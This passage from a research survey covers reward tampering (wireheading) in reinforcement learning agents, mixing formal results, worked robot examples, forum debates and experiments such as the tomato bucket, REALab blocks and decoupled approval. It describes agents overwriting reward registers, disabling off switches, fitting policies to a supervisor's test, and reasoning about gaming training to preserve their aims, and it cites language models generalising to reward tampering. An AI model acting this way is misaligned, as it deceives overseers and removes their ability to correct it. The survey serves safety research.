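The action that is executed may also differ from the one the policy chose. A supervisor may override the agent's choice, or a damaged motor may fail to carry it out. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe such cases with a modified-action Markov decision process. This adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a function that gives the probability that each action is executed, given the current state and the agent's entire policy. The function can therefore also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's program before letting it act.

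Suppose a cleaning robot can enter a room or wait outside, which earns 0.6. Inside, cleaning fast earns 1, cleaning slowly earns 0.7 and stopping earns nothing. A speed limiter replaces "fast" with "stop" nine times in ten. The best policy is to enter and clean slowly.

Q-learning and Sarsa credit each reward to the action that was executed, so they learn that fast cleaning earns 1, which is true whenever it happens. They differ in how they value entering the room:

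- Q-learning assumes that the best action will follow, so it values entering at 1.
- Virtual Sarsa draws the following action from the agent's own policy, which selects "fast", and arrives at 1 too.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was actually executed, so it values entering at 0.1.

Evolution strategies keep no values for actions. They try out many variants of the policy and move towards those with the highest total reward.

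Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to a policy that would be optimal if nothing modified the actions, provided they keep trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa takes later modifications into account but ignores any modification of its current action. There may be no policy for it to converge to, for example if the environment replaces an action only when the policy chooses it with certainty. Maximising total reward directly, as evolution strategies try to do, gives a policy that is optimal when actions are modified.

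The algorithms were tested in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal gives a small reward but makes many later actions random. The table shows what the algorithms had learned after 100 million training steps, next to the policies they would learn in the speed-limiter example.

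| Algorithm | With the speed limiter | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | enters, selects "fast" | 0.1 | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | enters, selects "fast" | 0.1 | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | waits outside | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | enters, selects "slow" | 0.7 | yes | no |

No algorithm did what a designer would want in both worlds. Those that ignored modifications left the off switch alone but did not avoid damaging themselves. The paper that introduced the two worlds suggested that algorithms behave differently depending on whether they learn about the policy they are currently following. Virtual Sarsa does learn about its current policy but still behaves like Q-learning, which counts against that explanation.

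In a third environment, a supervisor tested the policy in an imperfect simulation before letting it act. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa again ignored the supervision, Empirical Sarsa avoided the situation where the supervision applied, and evolution strategies found a policy fitted to the test. Each algorithm produced the same outcome in all 100 of its runs.

A designer can sometimes choose which modifications an agent learns about. If the speed-limited robot records the action it selected instead of the one executed, it learns through Q-learning that selecting "fast" earns only 0.1, so it enters and cleans slowly. This works only if the modification depends on the policy's probabilities in the current state, not on what the policy would do in other states. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model as a causal diagram and also concludes that ignoring how actions may be overridden is in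 general suboptimal. Langlois and Everitt think this suboptimality could be useful because it makes some agents easier to control.

### Becoming optimal in an unknown world

The convergence theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. In more general environments, no history occurs twice, and rewards may depend on something the agent did years ago. The remaining results concern these environments, which respond to the agent's past actions but not directly to its policy.

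*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two goals for an agent that starts without knowing its environment. The value of a strongly asymptotically optimal policy approaches the best possible value from the agent's current situation. A weakly asymptotically optimal policy only has to do so on average over time, so it may make serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare. In both cases, one policy has to succeed in every environment of a given class.

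Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the discount weights are computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. Three steps of "down" in a row reduce the value at the start from 0.5 to about 0.36. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can't accept such a loss infinitely often, so after some step T it never goes down three times in a row. A second environment is identical except that, after step T, three steps of "down" in a row unlock a reward of 1 forever. The agent sees the same rewards there, so it behaves the same way and never discovers the better option.

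Weak optimality is possible with a constant discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter's agent usually follows the best policy for the first environment on its list that is consistent with its history. At step k, it has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of about log k random actions. It explores for only about a hundred of its first million steps, but the bursts never stop and they keep getting longer. With a constant discount factor, only a fixed number of steps ahead matter much, so the bursts eventually become long enough to reveal any important mistake.

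No program can run an agent that relies on finding the first computable environment that fits its history, because no algorithm can always find that environment. No computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the class of computable environments, since one of those environments could predict each action and reward only the opposite one, as in the proof that AIXI is uncomputable. Under some reward weights, no policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal. If the weight at step k is 1/(k(k + 1)), the agent looks further ahead over time, and testing an option properly can take as long as the agent has already been running.

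Randomised policies can do better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq that is strongly asymptotically optimal, with probability 1, in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, provided its horizon is bounded, as it is with a constant discount factor. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more. Its value is an average over its future coin tosses, so a small and shrinking chance of exploring lowers that value only slightly, even though it never stops exploring for good.

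### Why such an agent must try everything

Like the earlier theorems on exploration, both definitions don't count what an agent loses by falling into a trap it can't escape. Regret is stricter because it compares the agent's total reward with what it could have earned from the start. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) shows that Thompson sampling keeps average regret close to zero in the long run if the agent can recover from its mistakes. No such guarantee is possible in general in a world with traps.

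Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even the weaker goal of asymptotic optimality is dangerous. Suppose the cleaning robot passes a staircase every day and has driven down it at most a few times, without lasting harm. Some computable environment matches everything the robot has seen, but in it the next drive down brings the maximum reward forever. If the robot never makes that drive, it does badly in that environment, so a robot that is sure to become optimal in every computable environment must eventually make it.

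The same argument applies to every computable behaviour that lasts a fixed number of steps. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try each one infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If the agent's reward cell stays within reach, writing to it is one such behaviour.

Suppose each trip down the stairs has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. Its chance of surviving 500 trips is less than 1%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. According to the theorem, any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point no recurring situation offers a recognisable chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents,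 covering only situations that make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The proof assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximum rewards forever, since an agent that had found such rewards could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the known asymptotically optimal agents behave this way even without the assumption. Exploration is so dangerous because the agent must succeed in *every* computable environment. An agent that can rule out a reward at the bottom of the stairs doesn't need to check for one. The theorem gives no time limit, so it doesn't show how soon a particular robot would come to harm.

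AIXI sometimes avoids this outcome because it may stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start and then acting on the result is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should play safe. It may therefore miss a permanent improvement that begins later, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given the dangers of exploring.

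"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" proposes that agents in dangerous worlds aim to match a mentor's performance instead of approaching optimal performance. Its agent, Mentee, lets the mentor choose its actions whenever it explores, and explores more often the more it expects to learn. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking for help approaches zero. The guarantee requires that Mentee's hypotheses include the mentor's policy and that Mentee's horizon is bounded, but the mentor need not be near-optimal. If the mentor never drives a robot down the stairs, Mentee won't do so as an experiment, though it may never learn about a better option that the mentor avoids.

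## Arguments over whether learning reaches wireheading

An agent that has to become optimal in every computable environment tries everything, so it will eventually write to its reward cell if the cell stays within reach. Ordinary learning systems don't have to meet that standard, and researchers disagree about whether they would discover wireheading. The 2022 forum exchange that linked wireheading to the halting problem was part of this disagreement.

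### The 2022 exchange

Leo Gao started the exchange with a post about reward in embedded agents. He distinguishes the learning algorithm from the policies it searches through. If the agent is embedded, some of these policies feed the sensors false data, or write a large number into the memory register that holds the reward function's output. Gao argues that the policies with the highest possible reward are of this kind, and concludes that a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm should tend to choose them.

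In Gao's view, an embedded agent has no well-defined reward channel, so a policy can aim only at some fact about the world, not at reward as such. One policy might clean the floor so that the scoring program reports a high value. Others might rewrite the program, change the register, or make a particular transistor misfire. Whether an agent wireheads then depends on how powerful the learning algorithm is, how easily a policy can wirehead, and which kinds of policy the algorithm tends to favour (its inductive biases).

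A follow-up post, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, distinguishes some of the things people call wireheading. Specification gaming is another name for reward hacking. In input tampering, the agent feeds the reward function the inputs it would receive in a desirable world, as when a robot tapes a photograph of a clean floor over its camera.

One commenter on Gao's original post doubted that a powerful optimiser would necessarily find the policies that set the register. The optimiser is embedded too, so it has to model itself to find the best policy. The commenter suggested that this recursive self-modelling might be uncomputable, or correspond to the halting problem, except where it has a solvable fixed point. The commenter gave no proof but asked Gao to rule the possibility out explicitly.

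### Overwriting a register needs no self-model

Suppose a cleaning robot can overwrite its reward register in four actions: drive to a wall panel, open it, plug into the port behind it, and write a 1. A policy that takes these four actions and then stands still is a short list of instructions, so any computer can run it. A learning algorithm can find out how much reward the policy brings by running it and reading the register, without predicting what the robot or the algorithm itself will do. The same is true of any other finite sequence of actions that overwrites the register.

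Learning can favour the four-action policy even if it is not the best one. Suppose cleaning earns 0.7 per step, while tampering earns nothing for four steps and 1 per step afterwards. In a training episode of n steps, cleaning earns 0.7n and tampering earns n − 4, so tampering earns more in any episode of 14 steps or more.

This comparison also shows that Gao's claim about the global optima needs a condition. Optimal policies tamper only if tampering yields more than honest work and the agent has enough time to make up for the steps spent tampering. If cleaning already earned 1 per step and the register could hold no higher number, tampering would only waste four steps.

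Choosing the best action can become uncomputable if the agent has to protect the register afterwards. Suppose the robot can secure it with one of two locks, and the building's computer runs a program M. The left lock fails if M halts with output 0, and the right lock fails if M halts with output 1. If the chosen lock fails, an engineer repairs the register and the robot earns nothing more. This problem has the same structure as the lever game, so no algorithm can choose, for every M, a lock that holds.

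With a discount factor of 0.9, however, this hardly matters, because simulating M for 44 steps before choosing keeps the loss below 1%, as in that game. The secured register is therefore worth at least 0.99, compared with 0.7 for cleaning. The problem is serious only for an agent that counts distant rewards in full, because a wrong choice can lose it almost all of its reward, however late the lock fails. For such an agent, the best way to secure the register forever can be uncomputable, even approximately. The agent might do better to keep cleaning if it can't tell which lock will hold.

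The commenter's exception for solvable fixed points also covers more cases than it may seem to. Reflective oracles show that consistent predictions exist for all programs at once if the predictions can be probabilities, and ordinary learning algorithms adjust a policy without calculating such a fixed point. A self-model can affect what an agent like Self-AIXI does, since it opens the panel only if it expects to overwrite the register afterwards. But if that expectation is wrong, it is probably because the agent has never opened the panel before.

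The commenter was therefore right that discovery is not guaranteed, but a shortage of experience is a better reason for doubt than uncomputability.

### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave a formal argument for wireheading in 2011, which Hibbard (2013) recounts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. They put theoretical agents in an environment with a delusion box, which an agent can use to raise the reward it observes, and showed that reinforcement learning agents choose to use it. Hibbard compares the box with a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which a rat could press a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. He considers the analogy precise for reinforcement learning agents, because the agent and the rat both raise a reward signal by their own actions. An agent without a reward signal has no exact equivalent.

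Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two rewards. A judge observes the state of the world and issues an inner reward, and the agent receives an observed reward, which may differ. A delusion function gives the observed reward for each inner reward. It leaves the inner reward unchanged if the sensor is intact, but if the agent has rigged the sensor to read 1, it returns 1 whatever the inner reward is.

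In their example, a chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose the program estimates that it will win 85% of its games, for an expected reward of 0.7. It also estimates that it has a 90% chance of rigging the sensor successfully, and that it would lose the game if it failed. Rigging then has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a program that maximises observed reward rigs the sensor. A weaker program would gain more from rigging but might not be able to work out how.

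The calculation starts from a program that already has accurate beliefs about the sensor and chooses actions by their expected observed reward. It does not explain how training would produce either.

### What an agent can learn about the source of its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives an argument about how such beliefs arise. It considers an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. The agent's designers send it a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and leave it to find out what that was. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. It then has an incentive to intervene in how the reward reaches it.

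Suppose the cleaning robot has two hypotheses. Under the floor hypothesis, its reward depends on how clean the floor is. Under the register hypothesis, its reward is whatever number the register contains. Both predict the same rewards as long as the scoring machinery works properly. If the robot writes a 1 to the register while the floor is dirty, the predictions differ. The robot learns its reward by reading the register, so it will read a 1, as the register hypothesis predicts. This kind of test can therefore refute only the floor hypothesis.

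Now suppose cleaning earns 0.6 per step and the robot assigns probability q to the register hypothesis. It can write to the register for one step and go back to cleaning if this earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, cleaning forever is worth 6 in discounted reward, and testing first is worth 10q + 5.4(1 − q), so the robot should test if q is above about 0.13. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.015, so a more patient agent should test on a weaker suspicion.

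The argument rests on several assumptions. Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent will generate hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does. The robot example requires some further conditions:

- The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts on the result.
- It does not start with a very strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended. With q at one in a million, neither version of the robot would run the test.
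- The test is cheap. If writing to the register might destroy the robot, q would have to be higher.
- The agent has some way to control its reward, and people do not stop it from doing so.

Cohen and colleagues also discuss five ways to avoid the problem: myopia (caring only about the near future), imitation learning, quantilization (choosing at random among the better actions from some trusted source), risk aversion, and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a goal from people's behaviour). They have concerns about all five. With myopia, for example, if the robot cared only about the current step, it would test only if q were above 0.6, which makes testing less likely but doesn't rule it out.

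In *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*, the forum user cfoster0 accepts that an advanced agent would plausibly generate hypotheses as well as a human, but asks which goals would drive it. A monk may be able to work out that narcotics would feel intensely rewarding, but that doesn't mean he will take them.

Michael Cohen replied that the assumption is about what the agent *will* do, not what it is able to do, and that the environment includes the process that produces the reward. The agent therefore deliberately models where its reward comes from. He regretted that the wording did not make this clear. He also said reward need not be the agent's ultimate aim. If a game-playing agent refines its idea of success by looking at how much reward it gets, and then pursues success, Cohen counts this as deliberately optimising reward, whatever the agent's deeper reason. Similarly, one could predict,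 without knowing his motive, what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House.

This reply works for agents that treat reward as their evidence of success. The monk does not, and the reply contains no argument that training produces agents that do. Cohen says his conclusion is about policies that perform well by the standard of reinforcement learning, which leaves open whether training finds such policies.

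### Updates strengthen what the agent has done

Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward changes an agent's motives without necessarily becoming one of them. The argument is based on credit assignment, the process by which learning determines which thoughts and actions to strengthen after a reward. If someone eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, credit assignment strengthens thoughts about reward, and the person comes to care more about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this is a path to wireheading. But if the person was thinking only about the pizza, there were no thoughts about reward to strengthen.

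A policy-gradient update also can't include the reward for an action that the agent never takes. A commenter on Gao's post compared this to a program that branches, where the gradient depends only on the branch that ran. The commenter therefore thought it a mistake to predict what training will produce from which policies have the highest reward, because each update depends on the agent's current policy.

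A similar problem would arise if the designers of a strong chess program started rewarding it for sending its king unprotected towards the enemy pawns. A program that had learned never to do this would never receive the new reward, however large.

Gao replied that this assumes a weak learning algorithm. An algorithm isn't limited to small changes to the current policy. At the extreme, it could be a large neural network with a detailed model of the world, which chooses policies to try as experiments and learns as much as possible from each. Gao also suggested that inductive biases might favour wireheading. If the simplest policy is one that aims at a memory register, training will probably find it. The commenter was very sceptical of using simplicity to predict what neural networks will learn, particularly in reinforcement learning.

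Another reply to Turner, which does not depend on rare discoveries, is based on errors in the reward. Suppose people rate an agent's answers, and the ratings are its reward. Because raters make mistakes, an agent that works out which answer will get the highest rating can almost always do slightly better than one that tries to give the best answer. If gradient descent reinforces whatever gets more reward, it should gradually reinforce reasoning about ratings. The agent would then pursue reward before it had ever tampered with anything, and it might recognise tampering as another way to get more.

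A small advantage in reward may not be enough for training to select a policy, however, because training often includes regularisation, which penalises some policies regardless of their reward. If one policy receives a reward of 0.705 and another 0.700, but the first has a penalty larger by 0.01, the second scores higher after the penalties are subtracted. The outcome then depends on details of the algorithm that a general argument does not cover.

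### How long the first success takes

The importance of untried actions depends on how soon the agent is likely to try them. Suppose the cleaning robot explores at random, and at each of the four steps to the register it takes the necessary action with a probability of 5%. The probability of taking all four in one episode is

0.05⁴ = 0.00000625

or one in 160,000. If a single action with the same probability were enough, the robot would overwrite its register once in 20 episodes. After 10,000 episodes, a robot that needs one action has almost certainly overwritten its register, while a robot that needs four has done so with a probability of only about 6%.

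Once the robot has succeeded, further successes come much sooner. Suppose the first one doubles the probability of each action to 10%. The whole sequence is then 16 times as likely, and the robot completes it once in 10,000 episodes. A second doubling raises the rate to once in 625 episodes, and a third to about once in 39. However, updates from other episodes may reduce the four probabilities again before the robot repeats the sequence.

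Rewards along the way can shorten the wait. Suppose the designers reward driving to the panel because dust collects there, opening it because the robot should clean behind it, and plugging into the port because the robot reports its battery level that way. Suppose also that after the first reward for a step, the robot takes that step half the time whenever it gets the chance. It then proceeds as follows:

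| Next step to discover | Chance per episode | Average wait in episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the panel | 0.05 | 20 |
| Open the panel | 0.5 × 0.05 | 40 |
| Plug into the port | 0.5² × 0.05 | 80 |
| Write to the register | 0.5³ × 0.05 | 160 |

The average total is 300 episodes instead of 160,000, and it would be 80 if the robot learned each step perfectly after one reward. None of the three intermediate rewards has anything to do with tampering, and the designers might have good reasons for each.

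The figure of 160,000 also depends on the robot making each choice independently. An agent that already understands computers may instead carry out a plan. If it tries to overwrite the register in one episode out of 1000 and succeeds in two thirds of those attempts, its first success comes after about 1500 episodes on average. The same knowledge may also lead it to avoid the register.

### Agents that avoid the first try

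*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* points out that an agent with a sufficiently accurate world model could predict by generalisation that a wireheading action it has never taken would bring a very strong reward. But it argues that the agent would not necessarily take this action, because the agent searches for plans that score well by its own internal model of reward. The agent may know that this score differs from the real reward signal and still act on the score.

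Early in training, reward usually coincides with success at the task, so a robot could come to pursue clean floors, high reward, or some mixture of the two. Suppose it mainly pursues clean floors and understands how its training works. It can then foresee that overwriting the register would bring a large reward, and that the resulting update would make it pursue overwriting instead, leaving the floors dirty. The robot therefore stays away from the register. People avoid highly addictive drugs for a similar reason.

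Gao treats people as reinforcement learners too, with the brain's reward circuitry as the learning algorithm and most of the rest of the brain as the policy. People know that electrodes in the brain could maximise their reward, but the circuitry can't respond to that reward until the electrodes are in place. It would then change the person to want to keep them. He sees addiction as a case in which the policy failed to foresee the consequences of an action, so people do sometimes wirehead, and foresight only partly protects them.

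A robot that explores at random cannot control its random actions, but it can use foresight to stay farther from the register and so reduce the risk of reaching it. By the earlier calculation, if the robot stays in a part of the building where reaching the register takes all four actions, random exploration leads there once in 160,000 episodes. If it waits beside the open port, one random action is enough.

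Such avoidance is plausible if reward and task differ only in extreme situations that the agent can stay away from. It is less plausible if they differ slightly all the time, as they do when fallible raters score the agent's answers. The agent can't avoid having its answers rated, and each rating may shift it a little further towards pursuing ratings.

Whether an agent avoids wireheading also depends on how training updates it. Suppose an agent wants to pick raspberries and knows that its training rewards picking blueberries. If each reward strengthens the thoughts and actions just before it, picking blueberries would turn the agent into a blueberry picker, so it should avoid them to preserve its aim. But suppose training compares whole policies at the end of each episode and keeps those with the most reward. An agent that refuses blueberries will then be replaced by another policy, so it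 should pick as many as it can to survive and pick raspberries later. Under this second kind of training, an agent that wants clean floors might overwrite its reward register to protect that aim.

### Judging futures by the present utility function

A designer could instead build an agent that doesn't choose actions by the reward it expects to observe. Hibbard proposed utility agents, which apply a utility function to the state of the world. For each action a, such an agent calculates

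V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

where B(s | a) is the probability it gives to each resulting state s, and u(s) is the utility of that state. The observed reward doesn't appear in this formula. If the chess program's utility is 1 for winning positions and −1 for losing ones, rigging the sensor gains it nothing. Everitt and Hutter compare this with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. A reward-maximising agent would enter the machine, and a utility agent would not.

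An embedded utility agent might still be able to rewrite its utility function. Suppose the cleaning robot's function gives 1 for each step with a clean floor and 0 otherwise, and the robot keeps the floor clean 70% of the time. It could install a function that always gives 1, after which it would stop cleaning. That future is worth 1 per step under the new function but 0 under the present one. Leaving the function alone is worth 0.7 per step under the present function, so a robot that judges futures by its present function leaves it alone.

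This protection depends partly on the robot correctly predicting its own behavior. If it wrongly assumed that it would continue cleaning after the change, both futures would be worth 0.7 per step by its present function, and it would have no reason to prefer either. The self-model only has to predict that the robot will stop cleaning if it gets the maximum score whatever it does.

The difficulty is that someone has to specify the utility function, which is hard for a vague goal such as making people happy. The function also has to work with the agent's internal representation of the world, which in a neural network may be unintelligible to its designers. A function meant to measure the temperature of a room might instead measure the agent's perception of it, which the agent could change by heating its thermometer.

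Agents that learn the utility function from evidence can still wirehead. Everitt and Hutter note that inverse reinforcement learning, in its most straightforward form, can give an agent a reason to alter its own sensory input so that the evidence points to a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

Their own proposal, value reinforcement learning, uses reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and allows only actions for which the reward the agent expects matches its beliefs about that function. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.95 to its owner wanting a clean floor and 0.05 to the owner wanting the floor left alone. The reward is 1 if the owner is satisfied and 0 otherwise. If the robot cleans, it expects a reward of 1 with probability 0.95, which matches its beliefs. If it overwrites the register instead, it is certain to read a 1 but believes there is only a 0.05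 chance that the owner is satisfied with a dirty floor, so the action is not allowed.

Without a restriction, the robot would overwrite its observed reward with 1, because it would read the 1 as proof that the owner likes the floor dirty and so expects a utility of 1, compared with 0.95 for cleaning. Everitt and Hutter prove that the unrestricted agent always assigns actions the same values as a reward-maximising agent. Their restricted agent may take an action only if, in every state that might result, the probability of each observed reward equals the probability that its beliefs about the utility function give to that reward. Overwriting fails this test because it makes a reward of 1 certain, while the robot's beliefs give that reward a probability of 0.05.

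For the actions that remain, Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent's value depends only on the states it expects to bring about and its current beliefs about the utility function, so manipulating the evidence no longer increases that value. The rule still permits some tampering. For example, the robot could clean the floor and replace the reward signal with a random one that reads 1 in 95% of cases, but it would gain nothing from the replacement.

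They prove this for an agent that takes one action, receives one reward, and has at least one permitted action. The designer also has to make the two sets of probabilities agree whenever the sensor is intact, and how to do this robustly is an open problem. To show that the agent learns the true utility function, Everitt and Hutter also assume that the observed reward is correct unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. Random exploration could violate this assumption. If the robot accidentally overwrote the register while the floor was dirty, it would read a 1, and with the two hypotheses above it would become certain that its owner wants the floor left alone.

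## Experiments in which agents could tamper with their reward

Since 2017, researchers have built small worlds in which an agent can either do a task or change what its reward depends on. They keep a true score so they can tell when a high reward comes from tampering. In each experiment, how the agent comes across the tampering and whether it learns to tamper from being rewarded both bear on the dispute between Gao and his critics.

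### A planning agent and a blue tile

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) uses AIXIjs, a JavaScript program that simulates approximations of AIXI. The agent moves around a square grid with sides of 7 to 20 cells. Each move reduces its reward slightly and bumping into a wall reduces it more, while a dispenser in one of the cells gives a high reward with a fixed probability. At the start, the agent knows the whole map except the dispenser's location.

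The grid also contains a blue tile. In the simplest version, stepping on the tile sets all later rewards to about 10¹⁶, far more than the dispenser could give. In a second version, the tile rewrites the reward function so that every state gives the maximum reward. Two further versions change what the agent observes, so that the most rewarding objects seem to surround it. These two benefit only an agent whose reward depends on its observations.

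The agent chooses its moves by tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves in a model of the grid and compares their rewards. The search looks only a limited number of moves ahead, called the horizon. If the tile is 12 moves away and the horizon is 10, no simulated sequence reaches the tile, so walking towards it appears only to lose reward. Even with a horizon of 12, the search may miss the tile. If the tile is six cells across and six cells up, at most 924 of the about 17 million sequences of 12 moves in four directions end on it. Tree search concentrates on moves that earned high rewards in earlier simulations, but the moves that lead to the tile don't stand out until one sequence reaches it.

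Majha and colleagues found that their agents sometimes missed the opportunity to wirehead, but took it consistently when the horizon was long enough. The paper demonstrates this effect but doesn't quantify it, since it reports neither the horizons nor the number of runs.

The result is still relevant to the commenter's suggestion that an embedded agent would have to model itself to find such a policy. This agent has no self-model, because like AIXI it plans its future moves instead of predicting them. When it missed the tile, it was because it had searched too little. However, the model it searches already includes the tile's effect, whereas a robot that learns by trial and error would first have to discover that effect.

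### A bucket that makes tomatoes look watered

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested agents that learn by trial and error. In one of their worlds, an agent waters tomato plants by walking onto them, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, which covers the agent's head while it stands there and makes all the tomatoes look watered to it. A separate score, which the agent never receives, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

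The researchers trained two algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each, in episodes of at most 100 steps. Rainbow is an elaborate form of Q-learning with a neural network, and A2C adjusts its policy directly. The researchers ran each algorithm 20 times with different random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of its runs because A2C was unstable. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes.

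Nobody showed the agents what the bucket did. Rainbow begins with entirely random moves and reduces their share to 1% over the first 900,000 steps. The grid has at most 100 cells, so an agent wandering through it for thousands of episodes will enter the bucket's cell many times by accident. Each time, its reward rises to the maximum and stays there until the agent leaves the cell. The agent then only has to learn to repeat a short walk it has already taken. Neither algorithm predicts its own decisions or plans with a model of the garden.

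As the paper points out, the agent cannot tell the bucket apart from a clever solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes. Both would produce the same rewards, so more training on those rewards could not teach it the difference.

An agent's knowledge of its own behaviour does matter in the whisky world, which Langlois and Everitt later reused. In this environment, drinking the whisky on the way to the goal makes 90% of the agent's later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky when trained with its usual Q-learning update, but learned to avoid it when trained with a Sarsa update. The Sarsa agent does not separately predict its own actions, but its reward estimates account for the random moves.

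According to Leike and colleagues, the usual version of Rainbow also learns quickly to avoid the whisky if each update adds up the rewards from three steps instead of one. This indirect form of self-knowledge only helped agents avoid a harmful change to themselves, and the agents in the tomato garden found the bucket without it.

### Reward stored in movable blocks

In the tomato garden, the agent can distort the observations its reward depends on, but it still receives the reward through a separate channel. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) removed this channel in *REALab*, a simulated three-dimensional world in which two blocks on the floor store the reward as the distance between them along one axis. A program writes a reward by placing the second block, and the agent reads the distance. The agent can also change the reward by picking up either block and carrying it away.

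Suppose the program stores a reward of 1 by placing the second block one metre from the first. If the agent carries the second block five metres further, the reading is 6 until the program puts the block back. If the agent instead moves the first block five metres in the opposite direction, all later readings are 5 too high, because the program still places the second block relative to the first block's original position.

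The task was to collect apples in a large room. Small apples were worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door, which the agent could unlock by standing on a sensor. Three agents learned this task from different kinds of feedback, all stored in blocks:

- The first received the change in its score as a reward. It went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.
- The second learned to copy a demonstrator, whose recommended action the blocks stored. It collected apples almost as well as the demonstrator and left the blocks alone.
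- The third received a rating of each action's long-term value and tried to get the highest rating at every step. It collected apples while it was far from the blocks, but picked up a block when an apple led it close to one.

The first agent behaved as one would expect from its feedback, because moving a block changed the reading much more than an apple did. The second agent could in theory have fixed the blocks at a constant value, making the recommended action trivial to copy. Kumar and colleagues did not see this happen, and they are unsure whether this kind of learning should lead to it.

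The third agent is a test of myopia, one of the five remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss. An agent that considers only the current step has no reason to cross a room to reach a block, because the first steps earn no reward. But once it is beside the block, it can tamper in a single action. How well myopia protects the reward therefore depends on where the task takes the agent.

Kumar and colleagues describe these behaviours without giving rates. They also say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to maintain its feedback mechanism. An agent exploring at random will also knock into blocks. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the error in the readings and the performance on the task, and comparing both with a baseline agent.

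### Learning from an action the agent did not take

The three agents in REALab differed in the kind of feedback they received. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) made a narrower change, to the action that the feedback is about.

Suppose a robot can either work or tamper. Its supervisor gives an approval of 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 5 to the approval the robot reads. An ordinary learner reads 1 after working and 5 after tampering, so it learns to tamper.

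With decoupled approval, the robot draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and the answer affects only the probability of the action it asked about. If the robot tampers half the time, its readings are too high by 2.5 on average, whichever action it asks about. The average reading is then 3.5 when it asks about working and 2.5 when it asks about tampering. The average for working is 1 higher however often the robot tampers, so the robot learns to work.

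Uesato and colleagues tried this in REALab with both policy gradients and Q-learning. The standard algorithms tampered, while the decoupled ones avoided tampering and still performed well on the task. The supervisor was a program whose approval ignored tampering, so the decoupled agents stayed away from the blocks without needing its disapproval. The comparison suggests that the standard agents tampered because their learning rule credits each action with the reading that action produced.

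The proof that this works makes two strong assumptions. The supervisor has to understand the long-term consequences of each action well enough to rate it, and tampering has to change all answers by the same amount. If tampering added 5 only to answers about tampering, a robot that tampered half the time would read 2.5 for tampering and 1 for working, and it would again learn to tamper. The Q-learning version also updates some actions more often than others, and without a correction for this, it can converge to a policy that tampers.

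### Language models that grade their own answers

Language models start out knowing a lot, including about computers and tests, so they might not need to discover tampering by chance. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained in environments they could game can generalise to tampering with their own reward. This matters for the argument about untried actions because, if practice at milder gaming can carry over to tampering, a model may start tampering without ever having been rewarded for it.

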